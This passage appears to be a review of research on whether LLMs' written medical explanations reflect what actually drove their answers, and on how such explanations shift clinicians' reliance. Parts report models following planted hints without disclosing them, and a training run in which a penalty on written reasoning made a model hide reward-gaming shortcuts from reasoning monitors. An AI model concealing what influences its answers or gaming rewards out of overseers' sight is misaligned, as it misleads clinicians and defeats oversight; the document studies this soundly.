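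The tests don't justify concluding that around 77% of the reasons in one study, and 90% in the other, had no influence on the advice.

### When two findings point the same way

One of Afolabi and colleagues' questions describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, silver hair, light skin, and white blood cells containing large pockets of microbes. The options include Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder that causes all of these. Suppose an LLM would diagnose the syndrome from either the hair or the blood cells alone. If a tester deletes only one of these details, the other is still enough for the LLM to give the same answer. Both reasons therefore fail the test, even though the LLM used both. The tester would have to delete both details together to show that they mattered.

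*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) points out that deleting one step at a time can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information still in the question. Afolabi and colleagues accept that this makes their figures a lower bound. Several findings often point to the same disease, both in exam questions and in real patients, so even a quite faithful explanation could score poorly.

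Sometimes the deleted fact is still stated elsewhere in the text. In the baby's case, the software removed "recurrent bacterial infections" from the first sentence, but the next sentence still stated that he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. An unchanged answer would therefore not show whether the infections had affected it.

Both tests also record only whether the chosen option changed. If deleting a finding cuts the probability of a diagnosis from 95% to 60%, the model may well give the same answer, and the finding will then count as unused.

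These tests are also limited because they edit the question rather than the written reasoning. After each deletion, the model starts again and writes new reasons, so the result shows whether the answer depended on the cited finding, but not whether it depended on writing the step down. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also normally reason in hidden text before they reply, so the short steps that Afolabi and colleagues collected may have described longer reasoning that nobody tested.

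### Answers that change by themselves

A changed answer can also mislead. A model that picks one of five options at random each time will change its answer after about 80% of deletions, so its causal faithfulness score will be about 0.80 even though nothing in the question influenced its answers.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* also reports how often each model's answers agreed when it was asked the same unedited question ten times. For GPT-4o mini, agreement was 92%, so at least 8% of its answers would change if someone asked again. The comparison below assumes that the deletion runs used the same settings.

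| Model | Answers that changed after a deletion | Minimum expected from asking again |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 8% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% |

OpenBioLLM has a higher faithfulness score than MedGemma, but nearly all of its changes could have happened without any deletion. There is much stronger evidence that MedGemma used some of the concepts it cited. DeepSeek-R1 still ranks first after allowing for random changes. On average across the six models, random changes could account for about half of the 23.3%.

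They may also help to explain what the paper calls the correctness paradox. Cited concepts appeared necessary for 40% of wrong answers but only 21% of correct ones, and models scored lower on this measure for questions they answered more consistently. The paper suggests that a model which always gives the same answer may be using a stable shortcut and inventing reasons afterwards. That is possible, but two other effects would produce the paradox even if the explanations were equally faithful throughout. Models tend to answer less consistently on questions they get wrong, and any inconsistency raises the score. Easy questions may also contain several clues that are each sufficient for the answer, which lowers the score.

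The researchers also tested two concepts in the newborn's case, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", that do not appear in the case as the paper prints it, because they are the model's own conclusions. If the researchers had nothing to remove, the answer must have changed for some other reason. If they removed the answer option about parathyroid hormone, the model could no longer choose it. Neither change would show that the concept had been a reason for the original answer. Excluding these two concepts lowers the score from 0.60 to about 0.33. The result for the heart defect is also doubtful, because GPT-4o mini changed its answer to this question even when the researchers only paraphrased it.

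### Controls that would help

Several additions would make deletion tests much more informative. Suppose an LLM recommends an urgent review for the woman on the surgical ward and cites her breathing rate of 26. A tester could first ask the same question 50 times, unchanged, to see how often the recommendation varies.

The tester could then delete something irrelevant, such as the number of her bed, because the deletion itself may disturb the model. The word "REDACTED" is unusual in a patient's notes and shows that somebody has hidden something. Afolabi and colleagues cite Madsen and colleagues' evidence that redaction behaves much like other ways of masking text, but they don't rule out a disturbance, and they call for tests with a neutral placeholder. Replacing "26 breaths a minute" with a normal "16" would leave no gap, but it would give the model information that her breathing is normal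 instead of just removing her breathing rate.

The most useful comparison would be with findings that the LLM did not cite. If deleting a cited finding changes the recommendation 12% of the time and deleting an uncited one changes it 3% of the time, the explanation contains information about which findings affected the recommendation, but if both figures are 12%, it contains none. Neither study reports this comparison, so it is hard to tell whether 10% or 23.3% is high or low.

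Finally, the tester should check that the finding is in the notes, remove every mention of it, and try removing the cited findings in pairs and all together. If the LLM still recommends an urgent review after all the cited findings are removed, they were not necessary for the recommendation.

### Adding a hint

Deletion tests check whether the model needed the reasons it cited, and hint tests check whether it left out something that influenced its answer. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same 100 questions and asked each model to explain its reasoning before answering.

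When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell from roughly 90% to 26%, 20% and 13%, respectively. Software searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint" and found them in 51 of Claude's 100 explanations and in none from GPT-5 or Gemini. The search could have missed subtle references, but the gap is too large for missed references to explain much of it.

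Claude chose the hinted option about as often when it mentioned the hint (41 of 51 cases) as when it didn't (39 of 49). A doctor who read the explanation in one of those 39 cases would have seen a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign that the answer came from a hint.

Claude never mentioned a correct hint, but correct hints changed only 11 of its 100 answers. The other 89 were the same without the hint, so leaving it out may have been fair. Omitting a hint shows that an explanation is unfaithful only if the hint changed the answer.

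The hints also stated outright which exam answer was correct. Such a statement carries some authority, and a model that has learned to follow instructions could reasonably defer to it. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a consultant's handwritten "?PE" (possible pulmonary embolism), or a patient who is sure that her pain comes from her gallbladder. Afolabi and colleagues did not test hints of this kind, and models could follow them at a quite different rate.

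A third experiment used the position of the correct option as a hidden cue. Each model saw three worked examples in which the correct option was always B, then a question whose correct option was not B. Models influenced by the pattern would have chosen B too often, but they chose it in only 1–2% of cases, and their accuracy rose slightly. No explanation mentioned position, which was appropriate because position had hardly any effect.

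Earlier researchers found that such patterns did sway older models, so a weakness can disappear from one generation to the next. Models newer than these three are already available, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis compares in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Hospitals should treat the percentages as a reason to test the model they plan to use, not as an estimate of how it will behave.

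### Changing one thing about the patient

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) avoids several of these problems by using realistic edits and asking each question many times. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender. One explanation presented the older woman's age as an advantage, although the model had mostly passed over the man of the same age.

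For medical questions, an LLM (GPT-4o) listed the concepts in each case, such as the patient's symptoms or test results, and rewrote the case without one of them. The model under test answered every version 50 times. The effect of a concept is the difference between the model's answers with and without it:

effect = Σ *P*′(*y*) ln [*P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*)], summed over the possible answers *y*

*P*(*y*) is the share of runs that gave answer *y* to the original case, and *P*′(*y*) is the share after the edit. If a model chose A in 90% of runs and B in 10%, and removing a concept changed this to 60% and 40%, the effect would be 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Comparing only the most common answer before and after the edit would miss this effect, because that answer is still A.

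Matton and colleagues then counted how often the explanations presented each concept as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these frequencies and the concepts' effects. It is 1 if the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, around 0 if there is no relationship, and negative if they mention concepts with smaller effects more often. The researchers used a statistical model to pool information across questions, which gave steadier estimates.

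On 30 MedQA questions about patients, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The more capable models did not score higher, but the 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude. These scores suggest that explanations contain some information about what drove the answer, but that much is missing or misplaced.

One question describes a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure and pulse are low, she is alert and oriented when she reaches hospital, and she refuses fluids and meals because she believes she is fat. Claude had to choose the best long-term treatment. Its explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07 on its answer, and nearly always mentioned her refusal of treatment, which had an effect of 0.10. They never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which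 had the largest effect of any concept, at 0.32. A psychiatrist reading the explanations would not have learned that her alertness affected the answer so much.

Even this example needs some caution, because the sentence that describes her as alert also notes that she is anorexic, and a careless edit could have removed both. Matton and colleagues found that GPT-4o's edits were generally good but sometimes contained errors, and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. The method also removes only one concept at a time, so if two findings are each enough to produce the same advice, both can look unimportant.

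### Influences that explanations leave out

The nursing example is troubling because the explanations hid a bias that most employers would want to know about. Matton and colleagues saw the same pattern in a wider set of 30 questions designed to expose social bias. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o consistently left out people's social identity, such as their wealth, whether or not it affected the answer.

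Safety training can also have a hidden influence. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale, and the model has to choose which is generally incompetent. Both GPT models nearly always declined to choose and gave the ambiguity of the situation as their reason. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models often picked the man who had asked for help. The situation was still just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the refusal.

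Demographic details had little effect on the GPT models' answers to the medical questions, and the models' explanations rarely mentioned these details. This is somewhat reassuring, but 30 exam questions can't show that these models treat patients equally. The medical test also removed demographic details instead of swapping them, so it did not directly compare a woman with an otherwise identical man.

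A hospital could make that comparison itself. It could give an LLM the notes of the woman on the surgical ward 50 times, then another 50 times with her sex changed to male. Suppose the LLM recommended an urgent review in 30 of the runs about a woman and 45 of the runs about a man. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance. If every explanation discussed only breathing rate and blood pressure, they would all have omitted the influence of the patient's sex on the advice.

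The test would not show whether the difference was justified. Sex and ethnicity sometimes matter medically, and when they do, a faithful explanation would mention them. It is also hard to change only one thing. A haemoglobin level of 125 grams per litre is normal for a woman but slightly low for a man, so changing the sex in the notes also changes what the blood test means. A clinician needs to read the edited notes before anyone concludes that the model is biased.

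Researchers can also change a detail that ought to alter the diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, a set of 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. The two cases in each pair differ in one clinical detail, which changes the correct diagnosis. When models failed, they typically kept the original diagnosis. If a model cites the decisive detail as its reason in one case but gives the same diagnosis when that detail changes, a doctor has good grounds to doubt the reason.

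### Similar patients, different reasons

A doctor who sees many explanations from one system will start to form an idea of what affects its advice. That idea is useful only if the system reasons about similar patients in similar ways. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) tested this with 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, diagnosed each case under three prompts, which produced 750 pieces of written reasoning.

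GPT-5.4 turned each piece into a graph. The nodes were mainly findings and possible diagnoses, and the links showed which findings supported a diagnosis, counted against it or helped to choose between two. Patel compared the graphs on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A model's reasoning about two cases from the same clinical group was hardly more alike (0.475 on average) than its reasoning about two cases from different groups (0.472). Two models' graphs were also hardly more alike when both models had reached the right diagnosis (0.488) than when both were wrong (0.484).

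The measure is crude, however. About 89% of the similarity score came from the general structure of the reasoning, such as how often findings supported a diagnosis, which is much the same for any disease. When Patel compared only the medical content, similar cases overlapped slightly more than dissimilar ones, but both figures were close to zero. Even two graphs extracted from the same text had a content similarity of only 0.43. Patel accepts that this does not prove the models lack stable patterns of reasoning. The study also did not compare the models with doctors, whose notes on such unusual cases might not be very consistent either.

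*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* similarly reports that pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but only 8.8% of the concepts they cited overlapped. Differences in wording probably explain part of this low overlap, because even a single model's cited concepts overlapped by only 3–13% between runs. For example, one run might list "cleft palate" where another lists "congenital dysmorphic features".

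Inconsistent reasons can still be faithful, since a model could base its advice on different factors in each case. But they make it risky to assume that what one explanation seems to show about the model will hold for the next patient. If two chatbots agree on a diagnosis for different reasons, their agreement doesn't confirm either set of reasons.

### Why training reasons to please readers may backfire

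Developers could respond to poor explanations by training models to write ones that doctors rate highly. This is risky because ratings reward plausibility. The ratings that Afolabi and colleagues collected from doctors and lay people in a separate experiment would have the same problem. Suppose the ward's alerts came from an LLM that relied partly on the 3 a.m. time stamp of the blood test, and its explanations mentioned this. Doctors would probably rate that reason poorly. The ratings could improve if the LLM stopped using the time stamp, but its predictions would get worse. They could also improve if the LLM kept using the time stamp but stopped mentioning it. Training tends to favour the second change because it doesn't make the predictions worse.

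Google saw something like this happen, although not in medicine. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning a reward without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, wording about shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

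If those signs track the number of shortcuts, about 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the start were silent. By the end, there were about 126 shortcuts for every 100 at the start, and about 46 of the 126 were silent. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the written reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

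Developers who avoid training a model's reasoning may still alter it by training the explanation that users see. In simple experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for mentioning something in its final output also removed that information from the chain of thought, even when it was relevant to the task. If the developers of a medical product trained only the displayed explanation, the hidden reasoning could therefore lose information too.

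Developers could instead reward explanations that pass deletion and swap tests, so that leaving out a real influence would lower the model's reward. They would need good controls, because a model could pass a simple deletion test by changing its answer whenever it detected a gap in the notes. It would then score well on faithfulness while giving worse advice.

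## What stated reasons do to clinicians' decisions

A reason that passes every test of faithfulness helps the patient only if it leads to a better decision. Suppose the doctor on call plans to wait until morning to see the woman on the surgical ward, but reads that her breathing rate has gone from 16 to 26 and gets up to see her. If she is deteriorating, the reason has helped her. An equally convincing reason for a false alarm could keep the same doctor away from a sicker patient. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly by giving clinicians test cases with known answers.

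### Two measures of reliance

Average accuracy cannot tell these effects apart. It helps to have clinicians record one answer before they see the advice and another afterwards. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, and calculated two rates:

adoption of correct advice = *a* / *W*

resistance to incorrect advice = *r* / *R*

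*W* is the number of decisions in which the clinician was wrong at first and the advice was right, and *a* is how many of those the clinician changed to match the advice. *R* is the number in which the clinician was right at first and the advice was wrong, and *r* is how many of those right answers the clinician kept. The adoption rate, *a*/*W*, is also called relative AI reliance, and the resistance rate, *r*/*R*, is also called relative self-reliance. A clinician who always follows the advice scores 100% for adoption and 0% for resistance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. The ideal is 100% on both, and low resistance is a sign of over-reliance.

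Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases alone, then sees the software's advice. The software is right in 20 cases the doctor got wrong, and wrong in 10 the doctor got right. If the doctor adopts the correct advice in 70% of those 20 cases and resists the wrong advice in 60% of those 10, the doctor gains 14 correct diagnoses and loses 4, a net gain of 10. If more persuasive reasons raise adoption to 90% and cut resistance to 20%, the doctor gains 18 and loses 8, again a net gain of 10. Average accuracy is the same, but twice as many patients get a wrong diagnosis that the doctor would have avoided alone.

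Most researchers do not report rates like these. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of LLMs in healthcare, over 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 274 papers on healthcare applications and excluded 84 because they contained no evaluation with users. Their final set contained 82 user studies. In their view, most evaluations of explanations still concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. Trust is a poor substitute for the two rates, because a doctor can make worse decisions even when they trust an explanation more.

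The review also left out studies in which people simulated the AI, on the grounds that explanations have to work within the limitations of a real model. That rule is sensible for a review of explanation design, but some of the clearest evidence on over-reliance comes from simulated systems, where researchers can decide exactly when the advice is wrong.

### Earlier experiments with images

Before LLMs became common in hospitals, researchers mainly tested explanations that marked parts of an image. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) had clinicians diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure in nine written cases. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Accuracy rose 4.4 points above the clinicians' baseline with a standard model and its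 explanations. It fell 11.3 points with systematically biased models, and showing explanations did not restore it.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how those explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations exposed a bad reason, as with the ward model's use of the 3 a.m. time stamp, but seeing it did not help the clinicians recover from the biased advice. However, Jabbour and colleagues tested image-based explanations, and a highlighted patch of bone is easy to overlook. A plain sentence such as "This prediction relies on the patient's bone density" might have worked better.

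In a similar 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians each read eight chest X-rays with simulated advice that was right six times and wrong twice. Some saw a box around the area the advice was based on, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians with boxes reached the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for the others. When it was wrong, both groups did badly, at 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with comparison X-rays. The boxes also led physicians to accept advice faster, whether or not it was right, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how useful they found the advice. Every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

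### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

LLMs can give reasons for a diagnosis in words, which gives the reader more to check than a box does. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned 24 of them to work alone, 24 to see a short answer from GPT-4, 30 to see a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, and 23 to see one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

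The radiologists with step-by-step reasons were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, 9.7 points more than those with the list and 7.2 points more than those with the short answer. The groups were small, so the 7.2-point advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 14.2 points. When the researchers allowed for differences in the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, that advantage was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Neither the list nor the short answer was significantly better than no help.

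Spitzer and colleagues intended the short answer to give a diagnosis without an explanation, but it averaged 63 words and could include a brief reason. The step-by-step answer averaged 189 words. The study therefore came closer to comparing brief reasons with full ones than to comparing answers with and without reasons.

The advice also changed with the format. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer. When it gave a list, the first diagnosis was right in 65%. One patient, a 59-year-old woman with a mass in a blind, painful eye and numerous masses in her liver, had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. In the step-by-step version, GPT-4 diagnosed eye melanoma that had spread. Its list began with "metastatic carcinoma" and didn't include melanoma, so any radiologist who chose from the list would have been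 wrong.

GPT-4's accuracy differed by one case in 20 between the short answer and the step-by-step version. If about 90% of radiologists follow correct advice, correcting one case could raise their average by up to 4.5 points. Much of the 7.2-point gain could therefore have come from better advice rather than from radiologists using the advice better.

Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways and got different results. Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But they had no significant effect when the analysis included only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. The researchers note that this second check excludes the cases in which the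 LLM's help made the most difference. Scores this high also leave little room for one format to do better than the others.

They also counted how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, which they call adherence. Subtracting each figure from 100% gives how often the radiologists overrode the advice.

| GPT-4's output | Short answer | List of five (first diagnosis) | Step-by-step reasons |
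|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the LLM's reasoning helps physicians spot and correct its errors. That looks right when step-by-step advice is compared with the list. Radiologists followed the list's wrong first diagnosis most of the time, and the researchers suggest that five named options can look like a complete set. But the table doesn't support the conclusion when step-by-step advice is compared with the short answer. When both diagnosis and explanation were wrong, 30.4% of responses matched the step-by-step advice and 30.6% matched the short answer. The two formats differed in the second row, where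 the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained an error. Radiologists who saw full reasons were more willing to accept the correct diagnosis, even though part of the argument for it was false.

Each format produced only a few wrong diagnoses, so a single unusual case could shift these percentages a lot. Adherence also differs from the two rates defined earlier because the radiologists gave no diagnosis before they saw the advice, so a radiologist who would have made the same mistake alone counts as having followed GPT-4.

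### Citations that seem to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues avoided that problem and tested a different kind of reason, passages from medical sources. They built a dermatology assistant called CORA. For exam-style questions, it searches 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook. An LLM plans the search, sometimes splits the question into two or three narrower ones, and retrieves the 50 closest passages. It then judges whether they are sufficient, a step the basic retrieval method lacks. If they are not, it writes down what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. Another model ranks the results, and the ten best passages go to the LLM that answers, with instructions to use only those passages and list the ones it used.

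Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's choice with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. CORA gave no written argument on these questions, so the passages were the only reasons the physicians saw. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

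Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted incorrect advice 64.6% of the time, so they were not following CORA blindly.

The published counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians would have scored about five points higher by copying it every time than they did when using it as advice. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would therefore prefer copying, even though the physicians would have lost all 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

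The results changed sharply with how the physicians had rated the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted incorrect advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer nearly always kept their own correct answer. Those who thought a citation supported the wrong answer gave up their correct one in 15 of 23 cases.

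They had good reason to pay attention to the citations. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of those where most of the raters thought the citations supported its answer, compared with 65.8% of the rest. In the remaining errors, a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without establishing the answer. For example, the invented sepsis guideline was current and on the right subject, but it didn't support moving the woman to intensive care.

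The contrast between 34.8% and 92.0% is large, but it is based on only 23 and 25 decisions. The true figures could plausibly be as far apart as 17% and 100%, or as close as 53% and 79%. The researchers also did not assign support at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found support because the answer had already convinced them. Harder questions could also have made the physicians less certain and the passages more confusing. In one result that Chanda and colleagues cite, people reported more trust in LLM answers that came with citations, even when the citations were random. This points to a causal effect, though not among physicians. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their subject.

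The 11.8-point rise in accuracy calls for similar caution. No group reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. The researchers also drew the questions from the 45.5% of their collection for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient. In a clinic, physicians would ask questions that CORA rated as lacking enough evidence as well.

### Text, saliency maps and both together

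*Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written reasons with pictures, which neither of those experiments did. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone for 20 X-rays, with a saliency map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. A model trained on radiologists' reports wrote the explanations.

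Three expert radiologists rated the medical content of the explanations, which Kayser and colleagues call explanation correctness. An explanation can score well even when the diagnosis is wrong, for instance by accurately describing a shadow that has some other cause. The researchers split the explanations into a better half and a worse half, which gives four combinations:

| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
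|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | *Revealing:* the AI suggests a partly collapsed lung, and the weak explanation helps readers see the mistake | *Misleading:* the AI suggests bleeding into the air sacs, and the explanation draws readers into agreeing |
| Advice right | *Confusing:* the AI correctly identifies aspiration (inhaled material), but the explanation puts readers off | *Convincing:* the AI correctly identifies pneumonia and explains it well |

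The formats made no significant difference to accuracy averaged over all the X-rays, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, people who had only text were 6.2 points less accurate than people who had only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than people who had both. In the misleading cases, people with text were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than people with no explanation. In the confusing cases, this readiness to agree helped them, and they were about six points more accurate than people with either of the other two kinds of explanation.

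Kayser and colleagues call this severe over-reliance. That is a strong term for the overall shift, since readers agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text explanations and 63.8% on average with the others. But the extra agreement depended little on whether the advice was good, and an explanation is supposed to help readers tell good advice from bad.

Text and map together worked best when the explanation's quality matched the advice's, as in the revealing and convincing cases. In those cases, the combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and by 7.1 points over text alone. One likely reason is that readers can compare the map with the text. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the map highlights the right shoulder, they can see that something is wrong. In the misleading and confusing cases, however, people with both did 3.9 points worse than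 people with no explanation, though the difference was just short of statistical significance.

A clinician can't know in advance which of the four combinations they are seeing. Wrong advice generally came with worse explanations, so mismatches between the quality of the advice and the quality of the explanation should be less common. The researchers chose X-rays to cover the range of explanation quality as evenly as possible, so their averages may not match those of a system in ordinary use.

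People's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. On average, participants ranked text first and maps last, below no explanation. They thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. All 16 clinicians in the OncoFlow survey asked for text and visuals together, which on this evidence was a better choice than text alone. But a supplier that asked its users which format they liked best could easily choose text, which produced the most over-reliance.

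### Why the results conflict

The quality of the advice probably explains much of the disagreement. Clinicians who behave like CORA's physicians gain about 64 correct answers for every 100 of their errors that the software could fix, and lose about 35 for every 100 right answers that it contradicts. The advice would make them less accurate overall only if the software contradicted right answers more than 1.8 times as often as it could fix wrong ones. CORA could fix 171 errors and contradicted 48 right answers, so the gains were much larger than the losses. With a badly biased model, like those in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the losses can exceed the gains even if clinicians treat the advice the same way.

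Specialists make fewer errors for AI advice to correct, and they have more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones. Consistent with this, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that lists of diagnoses from an LLM significantly improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. When the LLM gave biased answers, the gains shrank markedly, and adding chains of thought did not restore them.

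Specialists also resist wrong advice better, though not nearly well enough. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

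The effect of format is harder to judge because experiments rarely change format alone. Spitzer's radiologists stuck too closely to the first diagnosis on a list, while lists helped less experienced physicians with rare blood diseases. Written explanations generally seem to increase agreement with the advice. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) cite work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors. Whether more agreement is good depends on how often the advice is right.

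Reading reasons also takes time. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, people spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray with no explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and a map. Spitzer's step-by-step reasons would take about 45 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, not counting time to check them, and the radiologists had no time limit. A doctor with six alerts waiting might read only the first sentence, and a long explanation would then work much like a short one.

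Perhaps the most useful question about a reason is whether the reader can check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. A nurse can confirm "Her breathing rate is 26" at the bedside in a minute, and a radiologist can look again at the part of a scan cited in the reasons. CORA's physicians could read the cited passage, but they had no patient to examine, and the researchers had told them not to consult other sources. They could judge whether the passage looked relevant, but had much less to help them judge whether it settled the question.

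An AI's reasons can also seem to confirm a clinician's view independently when they only repeat it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs 61 published cases, with and without a clinician's own reasoning, and told the models to carry out their own analysis. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with an expert clinician's in 65.8% of runs without the clinician's reasoning and 93.5% with it. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models became less likely to include it, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

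A doctor who types "I think this is a clot" and gets back four good reasons for a clot has learned less than it seems. Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model the clinician was unsure recovered accuracy lost to misleading input. Doctors who asked the model before offering an opinion would avoid the problem altogether, but would lose the benefit of sharing their opinion when it is good.

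### From test cases to wards

Test cases differ from practice in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Somebody has already chosen the relevant facts, and the participants know that researchers are assessing them and have no other patients waiting. On a ward, a doctor can examine the patient, ask a colleague or repeat a blood test, all of which should help to catch bad advice. But the doctor may also be tired, and software that has been right for months may get less scrutiny than software that is wrong in three cases out of ten. None of these experiments measured patient outcomes.

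Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied conditions somewhat closer to practice in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation, and they included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer.

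The assistant also ran unseen during the other consultations, which gave the researchers a baseline that Spitzer and colleagues lacked. When its suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. Much of the apparent deference to the assistant was therefore coincidence, since physicians and software tend to make the same mistakes. The remaining 17 percentage points may be over-reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant. The cases were deliberately hard, physicians without the assistant could not look anything up, and one of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant. The suggestions always came with reasons, so the effect of the reasons cannot be separated from that of the suggestions.

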